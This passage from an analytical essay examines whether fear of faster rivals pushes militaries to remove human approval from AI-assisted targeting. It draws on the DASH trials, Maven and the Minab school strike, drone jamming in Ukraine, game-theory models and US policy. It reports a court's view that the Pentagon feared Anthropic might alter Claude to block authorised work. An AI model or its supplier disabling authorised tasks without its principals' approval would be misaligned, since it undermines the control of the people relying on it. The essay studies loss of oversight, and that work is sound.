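Officials gave very different figures for how much the machines improved planning. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three plans in about sixteen minutes, while the machines produced ten in roughly eight seconds, which is 400 times as many per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations sixteen times as fast and produced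 thirty times as many solutions. The two officials may have been measuring different things, but anyone citing Claude's figures should also cite Ohlund's.

Claude and Ohlund also described the errors differently. Claude said some machine plans would not work, often for subtle reasons such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Ohlund said the software's error rates were similar to people's. Both accounts can be true if the people also made mistakes. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said a single fix would have raised this above 90%.

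Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about twenty problems, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent a minute on each would need five hours to read the solutions to one problem. In practice she would choose from the top of a list that the software had ranked, so the ranking would largely determine her choice.

The third experiment, in September, gives the best evidence that speed need not reduce quality. American, Canadian and British personnel had to plan tasks such as carrying out an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting warship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that people took about nineteen minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable. The machines took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

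The comparison favours the machines in several ways. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately put people under stress and outside their normal training, and gave them about twenty pages of new material. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare tools. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the material for its software. The 97% is the best score among several tools, not the average. The simulation did not fully model weather, so staff introduced events such as airfield closures by hand. Factors like weather had caused problems for the software in July.

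The result is still a difficulty for Johnson's view that AI is problematic even for routine tasks in fast and complex combat. People do not seem to have a reliable advantage in unfamiliar planning problems, at least when someone has prepared the data well. But Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and drawing up possible plans is only one of thirteen steps towards an executable plan.

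DASH also gives little support for removing human approval. If an officer took two minutes to check a machine's plan, the whole process would take about three minutes instead of nineteen, and removing her check would save only two more. The published scores measured whether plans were viable, so they did not show that faster planning wins battles. Another DASH event in 2026 tested whether competing tools could work together through one government-owned interface. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no error rates for that event, but quotes Ohlund as wanting to move on to ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer".

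### Maven in the war with Iran

Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon, has been used in war. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. Computer vision marks possible targets. A user can select one, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. This work once required eight or nine separate systems.

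Maven's best-known result comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about twenty people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. This is a large saving in labour, but it does not mean the smaller group was faster.

The claims about Iran are larger and harder to check. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that American forces used Maven to conduct strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. CSIS calls the 1,000 targets of the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no earlier count. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026), a spokesperson says that peak daily use, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text a language model processes), rose by 4,425%. This heavy use doesn't show that the system made strikes quicker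 or better. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the war. Al-Monitor presents Maven's central role as an assumption ("it can be assumed"), though a reasonable one.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that AI tools cut processes from hours or days to seconds. According to DefenseScoop, he also said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and he did not name the systems.

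### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 100 children, though counts of the dead vary. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not possess. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. Five months after the strike, Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* noted that the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings.

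Much of the rest comes from officials who spoke anonymously about an unpublished inquiry. In March The Washington Post (2026) confirmed with two such sources that a preliminary investigation pointed to the US military, probably because of an intelligence error. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. It also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN about repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, which officials allegedly ignored.

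Officials told Bloomberg that some staff involved in the school bombing relied too heavily on the AI system Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The officials also blamed an order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets, and cuts to the teams that protect civilians. No member of those teams reviewed the site.

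It is unknown whether software proposed the school as a target. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, an Anthropic AI model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. People compiling a target list by hand could have included the school because of a database entry that was years out of date.

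If the accounts of old imagery are right, speeding up the end of the process achieved almost nothing here. The target was a building that was not going to move, and the cycle had begun with an image taken seven years earlier, so cutting the last few hours to minutes made no noticeable difference. Someone could have used those hours to look at a newer image.

A faster campaign also needs a lower error rate. If one target in a thousand is a mistake, a force that strikes 100 targets a day makes one mistake every ten days, and a force that strikes 1,000 makes one every day. Automation could help here too. After the strike, Palantir added tools that review the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. If someone had built this check before the war, the same software that shortened the work could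 have run it in a few more seconds.

### Jamming in Ukraine

Ukraine is often the first example given of a war that is pushing weapons towards autonomy. Drone operators there more often lose contact with their drones than decide too slowly. If decision speed were the main cause of the push, we would expect the two armies to be keenest to replace operators where they decide most slowly.

A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. Near the target, jamming or low ground often cuts the radio link. Software can solve this by tracking the target after the operator has chosen it and steering the drone for the last few hundred metres. A drone flying at thirty metres a second covers 300 metres in ten seconds. If jamming would otherwise stop seven drones out of ten in that stretch, the software could save all seven, even if the operator took just as long to choose the target.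 Under the American definition, such a drone is still semi-autonomous.

Ukraine used AI for a similar reason in its attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025. Ukraine's security service said that operators controlled the drones, but that some drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route with the help of AI. The software took over because the link had failed, not because a person was deciding too slowly.

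Russia and Ukraine have also responded to radio jamming by fielding large numbers of drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot disrupt. The cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag. It also keeps a human pilot in control until impact, so an army would adopt it mainly to resist jamming rather than to make decisions faster.

A shortage of operators creates a separate pressure to automate. If ten pilots each spend twenty minutes on a flight, they can send 30 drones an hour. If software flies the drones to the area and each pilot spends only two minutes choosing a target, they can send 300, and a person still approves every attack. Each decision takes as long as before, but the pilots no longer spend most of their time flying.

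This inference rests on which remedies the armies adopted and what those remedies do, so it cannot show exactly how much jamming, labour and speed each matter. Speed matters in some cases, such as steering an interceptor into a fast-moving drone. The low success rate that Matviyuk describes is also a reason to leave the choice of target to people for now. But if jamming is the main reason for automating, the war in Ukraine gives little support to the claim that militaries must automate because their rivals decide faster. Either side would want a drone that survives jamming even if the other made decisions slowly.

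### What limits the cycle in each domain

The table applies these findings to different kinds of fighting. The rows on mobile launchers and strategy rest on reasoning rather than measurements.

| Domain | What mainly limits the cycle | What removing human approval gains | What it costs in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in missile defence | Flight time of the incoming missile | Sometimes the only chance to fire in time | Shooting down friendly or civilian aircraft |
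| Cyber defence | Finding, testing and reviewing repairs | Up to a day or so, which matters if exploits appear within hours | Faulty repairs, which people can often reverse |
| Close-range air combat | Manoeuvre, aim and reaction time | Possibly a lot, though the clearest win came in a simulator | Collisions and attacks on the wrong aircraft |
| Small drones under jamming | The radio link and the number of operators | Little if a person can choose the target before the link fails | Missed camouflaged targets and attacks on the wrong ones |
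| Planning air operations | Staff time, then flights and munitions | About two minutes, after software has already saved about eighteen | Subtle faults in 3% of the best tool's plans in one trial, and about 30% of another tool's in an earlier one |
| Strikes on fixed sites | Age of the intelligence, aircraft and munitions | Almost nothing, because the target stays put | Old mistakes in a database become strikes on civilians |
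| Strikes on mobile launchers | How soon the launcher moves and how close a weapon is | Minutes, which matter only if a weapon is already near | Attacks on decoys and civilian lorries |
| Strategy and command | Politics, scarce data and disputed goals | Very little | Potentially a war that neither government wanted |

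## How each side's fear leads both to remove human approval

Removing human approval brings little advantage in most kinds of fighting. But a government has to decide before a war whether to remove it, based on how much it thinks speed will help and what it expects its rival to do. If it is afraid enough of being the only side to keep approval, it may drop it even though it would prefer that both sides kept it.

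### Two games

Game theorists study such choices by giving each outcome a score. Suppose two governments each choose between keeping human approval and automating fully, and neither learns of the other's choice in time to react. The table shows one government's scores for the outcomes in two different games. Its rival scores them the same way.

| Outcome for this government | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
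|---|---|---|
| Both keep approval | 3 | 4 |
| It automates alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both automate | 2 | 2 |
| It keeps approval alone | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each government scores higher by automating, whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps human approval, a government scores 4 by automating and 3 by keeping approval. If the rival automates, the scores are 2 and 1. Both governments therefore automate and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by keeping approval. A promise alone doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking it whether or not the other kept its word.

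In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Here both governments prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, and automating is only insurance. If a government thinks its rival will keep approval with probability *q*, keeping approval scores 1 + 3*q* on average and automating scores 2 + *q*, so restraint is better if *q* is above one half. Two governments that both want restraint will still automate if each sees only a 40% chance that the other will keep approval. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance can change their minds.

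*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of scenarios for testing language models, presents autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. A defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on strike drones and rapid deployment, and the worst outcome is to accept limits while the rival deploys rapidly in secret. But when Cobben and colleagues sorted a large catalogue of AI risks by game, the risks that involved several actors fitted an average of three games each. The figure is rough, because a language model did the sorting and could pick more than one game. Still, it is a good reason not to assume the prisoner's dilemma applies just because it is the best-known game.

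### How the value of speed changes the game

A small extension shows when each game applies. Let *d* measure how decisive speed is, from 0 to 1. If only one government automates, it gains 4*d* and the other, which keeps human approval, loses 8*d*. The loss is larger because a government fairly content with the status quo has more to lose from defeat than to gain from victory. Automating also lowers a government's payoff by 2, to account for accidents, attacks on the wrong targets and weaker control over its own forces. If both automate, their speeds cancel out and each loses 2.

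If *d* is below 0.25, keeping approval is better whatever the rival does. Planning an air operation probably falls in this range, since removing the officer's check saves two minutes before a two-hour flight. If *d* is between 0.25 and 0.5, the game is a stag hunt. Above 0.5, it is a prisoner's dilemma.

The case for keeping human approval weakens gradually as *d* rises. At a *d* of 0.3, a government needs to be one-third sure of its rival's restraint to keep approval. At 0.4 it needs to be three-quarters sure, and at 0.5 even certainty is barely enough. People who disagree about which game militaries are playing may therefore be disagreeing about how decisive speed is, and each could be right about a different kind of fighting. Since governments act on their estimate of *d*, a persuasive briefing on machine-speed warfare could turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma even if the weapons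 stay the same.

If a government is also ambitious, and expects to gain as much from being faster as it would lose from being slower (8*d* in both cases), the game is no longer a stag hunt. Once *d* passes 0.25, automating is the better choice whatever the other side does.

All this assumes that governments would rather have both sides automate than be left behind. If they thought two automated forces would probably stumble into a terrible war, they might prefer to be left behind. Game theorists call this situation chicken, and a government in it should hold back if it expects its rival to automate. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) doubt that rivals would hold back. They point out that both superpowers kept building nuclear weapons during the Cold War, despite widespread fears of mutual ruin, because each was afraid of a strategic disadvantage.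 This shows that governments have accepted a shared danger to avoid falling behind, although building more weapons is different from letting a machine decide to fire them.

### Automation by degrees

Militaries usually automate by degrees, so a model with only two choices leaves out much of the race. Lewis Richardson, who studied the causes of the two world wars, described arms races with a pair of equations. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, write them as

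d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

where *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of armament. *k* and *l* measure how strongly each reacts to the other, *a* and *b* how strongly expense holds each back, and *g* and *h* the hostility between them.

To apply this to automation, let each side's level be the share of its decisions to use force that machines make without human approval, from 0 to 1. If the two sides are alike and *a* and *b* are 1, each side's level stops changing when it equals *g* plus *k* times the other's level. Here *g* is the level a side would choose if its rival automated nothing, and *k* is how strongly it responds to its rival. (This *k* has nothing to do with the *k* in the contest formula.)

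With *g* at 0.2 and *k* at 0.5, both sides start at 0.2, respond to each other by moving to 0.3 and then 0.35, and settle at 0.4. With *k* at 0.9, they go from 0.2 to 0.38 and then 0.54, and in the seventh round they reach the ceiling of 1, which is full automation. In general they settle at *g* / (1 − *k*), or at 1 if that is lower:

| | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.7 | *k* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
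| *g* = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1 |
| *g* = 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *g* or *k* for military automation. But they show that neither side has to overreact for both to automate fully. In Richardson's equations, levels settle if *ab* is greater than *kl*, a condition Faria and Martynyuk describe as self-restraint outweighing mutual fear. With *k* at 0.9, the two sides meet this condition, since 1 is greater than 0.81, but they would settle at a level of 2, above the ceiling of 1. Both would therefore automate fully, even though each responds to its rival less than one for one and could truthfully call its response moderate.

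A cautious government can also find some hope in the model, because its restraint can keep both sides below the ceiling. If both sides have a *g* of 0.2, but the cautious side has a *k* of 0.5 and the other 0.9, they settle at about 0.55 and 0.69 respectively.

Anything that makes automation attractive regardless of the rival's level raises *g*, such as jamming and the shortage of drone operators in Ukraine. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a literature review, adds cost, since thousands of autonomous drones can be much cheaper than traditional aircraft. It also reports that Ukrainian commanders have asked for more autonomy to match the speed of combat, which belongs partly under *k*. A side's *k* rises if it believes speed is decisive or suspects that the rival is hiding how much it has automated. Dispersed bases, and other forces that can survive being slower, reduce *k*.

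Slow reactions can destabilize even a restrained pair. Faria and Martynyuk add a delay before either side responds to changes, to allow for intelligence work, parliamentary debate and the building of factories. They prove that beyond a certain delay, the levels swing back and forth instead of settling. If the model's unit of time is a year, the swings begin at a delay of about a year when *k* is 0.5 and about ten months when it is 0.9. New software needs no factory, but intelligence about a rival's software could easily arrive that late, and each government would then be reacting to the other's past level of automation.

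### Why each side assumes the worst

Outsiders cannot see whether a drone's software waits for human approval, and its owner can change that software. Scharre told Rodriguez that a country can compare its ships, tanks and aircraft with a rival's, but may have no way to compare their swarming algorithms except to "fight them and find out". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly notes that AI "escapes easy counting" and that assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

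According to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a workshop proceedings, efforts to detect the misuse of AI have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and is hard to monitor. Monitoring hardware may work for large computing centres, but it is much less useful for verifying human approval, since the same drone can operate with or without it.

Suppose a government is 70% sure that its rival keeps human approval, and its inspectors watch one of the rival's drones wait for a person before firing. A rival that keeps approval will always pass this test, but one that plans to drop it will also pass, say, 95% of the time, by loading different software for the visit. The inspection therefore raises the government's confidence only from 70% to 71%. If the inspectors were counting missiles instead, and a cheating rival could hide extra missiles only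 10% of the time, a clean inspection would raise the government's confidence to 96%. In the stag hunt where restraint required 75% confidence, the government would keep approval after the missile inspection but drop it after the software inspection.

Even an honest inspection shows only whether a military requires human approval now. A warship's crew can switch on the ship's automatic mode when a fight begins, and a military could do the same with a whole force that had required approval throughout peacetime. If a government is 90% sure that its rival requires approval now, and 60% sure that such a rival would still require it after the first losses, it can be only 54% sure that approval will last into a war. The rival could reduce this doubt by building weapons that cannot fire without a person, but it would give up an option it might want in a desperate war.

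Even a government that is certain its rival prefers restraint has to wonder whether the rival trusts it in return, because a distrustful rival will automate out of caution. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) describes this uncertainty about intentions as the core of a security dilemma in AI and argues that pressure to keep pace could greatly reduce human control.

Planners lean towards the worst case because wrongly trusting a rival does more harm than automating needlessly. In the extended model, a government that automates needlessly at a *d* of 0.4 ends up 0.4 worse off than under mutual restraint, while one that wrongly trusts its rival ends up 3.2 worse off. Uncertainty alone does not always make people assume the worst, since a government that knows little about its rival's software could just as easily underestimate it.

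### How approval fades

Human approval can lose most of its value without being abolished. Suppose an officer reviews 12 targets an hour, spending five minutes on each. If new software finds 120 an hour, she still approves every strike but has only thirty seconds for each target. Grey and Segerie report that operators under battlefield stress often have only seconds to verify a suggested target, and that automation bias is common in similar situations.

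An officer could take longer to review a target, but her superiors might blame her for the delay. In Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026), Anisha Mohammed argues that when software presents its recommendations with high confidence, disagreement can look reckless and delay can look incompetent. Mohammed doesn't measure this effect, but fear of a faster rival would probably make it worse. An officer who takes five minutes over a target has to explain why, while one who approves it in ten seconds usually has to explain herself only if something goes wrong.

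The next step is to approve targets in batches. If the officer approves ten targets at a time, she again has five minutes per decision. If 1% of the targets are mistakes, almost one batch in ten contains at least one mistake. Rejecting a batch because of one doubtful target also delays the other nine. Under the American definition, she remains in the loop as long as each batch is a specific group of targets.

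Her superiors may then move her from "in the loop", where the weapons need her approval to fire, to "on the loop", where they fire unless she vetoes it. If she is busy or out of contact for 10% of the decisions, the weapons will now fire in those cases without anyone having checked, whereas before they would have held fire.

Finally, she and her superiors can set rules in advance and leave individual decisions to the software. Grey and Segerie describe reports that Israel's Lavender system scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that officers set the score above which someone could become a target. Lavender did not authorise or carry out strikes. But once officers have set that threshold, a person who approves the resulting names one by one may add very little.

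*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defends a version of this last step. It argues that direct human control cancels out the speed that makes automation useful, and that people should move from controlling each action to "mission command", in which they set the aims and delegate the rest. Armies have long commanded people this way, and a carefully written rule may well be better than a rushed approval. But mission command relies on subordinates to notice when an order no longer makes sense. A lieutenant who finds a field hospital where her orders describe an ammunition dump can call off the attack, whereas software may do so only if someone anticipated that case.

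Because each of these steps is small, a military can lose track of how much it has automated. It may report that people approve every strike and sincerely believe it has automated almost nothing. Its rival sees how fast it fires, concludes that no one could be checking the targets, and automates in response. The first military then sees the rival's automation as unprovoked.

### Faster war and less testing

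Automation can also increase the need for more automation. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that as AI speeds up combat, people find it harder to make well-informed decisions in time, so militaries hand more decisions to AI, which speeds up combat further. They think people may eventually be unable to assess the battlefield and have to leave decisions to machines.

In the Richardson model, this means that *k* rises as the two sides automate. Suppose *g* is 0.2 and *k* starts at 0.5, the values that previously led both sides to settle at 0.4. If *k* rises by 0.2 times the current level of automation, they settle at 0.5 instead. If it rises by 0.4 times the level, they never settle below full automation. In that case, their steps shrink at first, from about 0.12 to 0.04, then grow again. An observer who saw the race slowing halfway through could wrongly conclude that it was about to stop.

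Hendrycks and colleagues rely on reasoning rather than measurements to argue that each side's fear leads both to remove human approval. This feedback is probably strongest in fights such as cyber defence, and weaker where flight times or missile stocks limit how fast the fighting can go.

Militaries can also trade safety for speed before the fighting starts by fielding weapons with less testing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and it then avoids a disaster with probability *s*. The teams' "enmity" ranges from 0, where they do not care who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

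The chance of disaster is 50% when there are two teams with full enmity and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet toward the bad outcomes, in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others' cuts until none would gain by cutting further.

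The most surprising result is that information can make the race more dangerous. If the two fully hostile teams each know their own capability, or each know both teams' capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. When both capabilities are public, a leader who sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

This is compatible with the idea that secrecy drives the race, because the two arguments concern different kinds of information. In a stag hunt, a government needs to know whether its rival will keep human approval. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing how capable the teams are increases the danger. If both arguments are right, militaries should reveal how people control their weapons but keep quiet about how fast the weapons are.

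The model fits military automation imperfectly. It has a finish line and a single winner, whereas armed forces compete for decades and can restore a check they have dropped. They also cut corners even without pressure from a rival. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* describes how the American programme for the V-22, an aircraft with tilting rotors, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition because of schedule pressure. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline.

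### Whether this is an arms race

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that autonomous weapons are "bound to foment an arms race". Scharre denies that military AI competition is an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires that competition between rivals make their military spending grow abnormally fast. Military spending normally grows 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows more than 10%. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In 2025 he told Rodriguez that the share was roughly 1%, and described the United States and China as being in an "adoption competition" over who could make better use of the technology.

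Scharre is right by Wallace's definition, because even if the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in a year, its total budget would have grown by less than 1%. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that profit drives much of the wider competition in AI, that the leading companies are not building weapons, and that people can choose statistics to support almost any story about who is ahead.

But spending is a poor measure of how quickly militaries are removing human approval, because removing it costs almost nothing. A navy that switches its guns to automatic does not need a larger budget and may spend less on staff. Scharre himself accepts that militaries could fall into an "arms race in speed", more like the competition between predators and prey than the building of battleships before the First World War. He calls this a security dilemma. So he agrees with Altmann and Sauer more than their wording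 suggests.

Talk of an arms race still matters if governments believe it, and Scharre warns that it can encourage rivals to skimp on testing. According to Lawfare, US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth has said that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment between people and AI. A Chinese planner who reads this has a reason to lower her estimate of *q*, even if American officers still approve every strike.

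### Commanders who want control

Commanders do not want weapons they cannot control, which is the best reason to doubt that fear will lead to full automation. Scharre told Rodriguez that senior American officers commonly want humans to stay in the loop because they know that AI makes mistakes. Automation can also weaken political leaders' control over their forces. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre notes that forces fighting at machine speed would act faster than their own leaders could decide, so they could widen a war before their government had decided whether to.

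In the extended model, this interest in control raises the cost of automating. If that cost rises from 2 to 3, keeping approval remains the better choice, whatever the rival does, until *d* reaches 0.375 instead of 0.25, and the prisoner's dilemma begins at 0.75 instead of 0.5. Commanders who value control can therefore resist a fair amount of pressure to automate, but enough pressure will still lead them to do it.

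Their caution also has limits. Scharre points out that militaries tolerate accidents that few other employers would. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents between 2006 and 2020, almost a third of all deaths in the forces. Officers who accept such losses as part of preparing for war might also accept some from automated weapons. Scharre also compares their attachment to human control with the cavalry's lack of enthusiasm for tanks. He thinks people may be worth keeping in control even if AI becomes better at many decisions, but he expects armed forces to adopt whatever works on the battlefield.

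*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that wars outside the great powers produce new military uses of AI, which then spread and put pressure on the great powers to match them, though it concedes that some steps in this argument are less secure than others. Such wars could also reduce the pressure. Governments everywhere would see speed as more decisive if a fully automated force won quickly, but they would see automation as more dangerous if that force shot down its own side's aircraft.

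## What governments have done and whom they say they are answering

If mutual fear is pushing governments towards full automation, we would expect them to be loosening their rules on human approval and citing a rival's machines as the reason. Their decisions and statements are some evidence of whether this is happening, although ministers can also cite a rival to justify policies they already wanted. A government can buy 100,000 drones and still require a person to approve every attack, so buying drones does not show that it has loosened its rules.

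### Replicator and the size of China's forces

Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary of defense under President Biden, approved the current version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. That August she announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and said it was an answer to China.

Hicks was worried about China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. Replicator's cheap drones were therefore a response to China's size rather than to faster Chinese decision-making, and the program did not change the rules on human judgment. By most accounts, the Pentagon had received hundreds of drones, not thousands, when the program's two years ended.

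### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told senior Pentagon staff to turn the American military into an "AI-first" force. One project in his memorandum, Swarm Forge, brings together combat units and technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI, according to Shephard Media's *US pledges to become "AI-first warfighting force"*. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Hegseth also ordered the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models.

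Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it did not prohibit any particular weapon. The directive therefore does not rule out the lawful use of a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself.

Anthropic refused to allow its AI model, Claude, to be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, says the company argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Talks broke down in February. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allows the Pentagon to bar its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. He made the decision formal on 3 March.

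Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In August a Californian court struck down one designation, ruling that it was retaliation for the company's public statements, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In late September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive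 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it, given its record in three similar cases since 2018.

The argument that won in September was about whether the Pentagon or its supplier controls the software, and it did not depend on anything China or Russia has fielded. Anthropic's supporters were the ones who brought up China. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials told the court that the government could lose access to advanced AI because of the ruling while it competes with China. The claim that the US is in a race can therefore be used to argue for accepting a supplier's limits as well as for overriding them.

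The Pentagon would not let a supplier rule out full autonomy, but the dispute does not show that it had decided to adopt it. The dispute may still have weakened a restraint on automation, because a supplier's refusal makes it harder to automate, and the former officials warned that AI developers would now be less willing to set limits.

### The targeting doctrine

The most explicit official version of the OODA-loop argument is probably in the American targeting doctrine, which explains how the armed forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg revealed it in June. According to NDTV, the document describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating each action, and discusses future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries'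 advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

This is close to the fear in the race model, but the passage comes from a chapter on the future and uses the word "may". Elsewhere the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It also says AI-assisted decisions need clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a process that lasted several years and drew on exercises, wargames and forecasts. If so, they were not a quick response to something a rival had just done.

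A sentence like this can still affect a rival. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Chinese planner is 70% sure the United States will keep human approval in a war. She thinks a military that means to keep it would write such a sentence 40% of the time, and one that means to drop it 90% of the time. After reading the sentence, she should be only about 51% sure. In the simple stag hunt, where restraint requires more than 50%, she would still narrowly favour keeping approval. American planners may have meant only to prepare for an unpleasant possibility, but she has no good way to tell, and the Pentagon's decision to keep the document to itself probably does not reassure her.

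### NSPM-11 and the missing directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. In it he claims that America's competitors use AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he names no competitor and gives no example. He also orders the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, including how other countries use and govern it. This order suggests that the agencies did not yet know enough, although it would make sense however much they knew.

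Rivals are only part of Trump's explanation. He also blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for depending on single suppliers. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), cites "surging demand" for AI within the government. The memorandum requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend, or change it substantially without the government's approval. This requirement seems to respond more to the quarrel with Anthropic than to a foreign military.

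The memorandum requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, but it does not require a person to approve each use of force. A system with a countdown that an officer can stop meets that definition, so a military could move people from in the loop to on the loop and still comply.

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. As of early December, there was no public sign that Hegseth had replaced the 2023 version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. It is therefore too early to say that the United States has loosened its main rule on autonomous weapons. Trump also ordered a yearly review of the directive, so even a cautious new version would not reassure a rival for long.

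The Pentagon says that nothing has changed. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is wrong if "in the loop" means approving each use of force, because the directive permits autonomous weapons. Another official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". If switching a ship's gun to automatic counts as the critical decision, that would be true no matter how many targets the gun then chose by itself.

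### Congress

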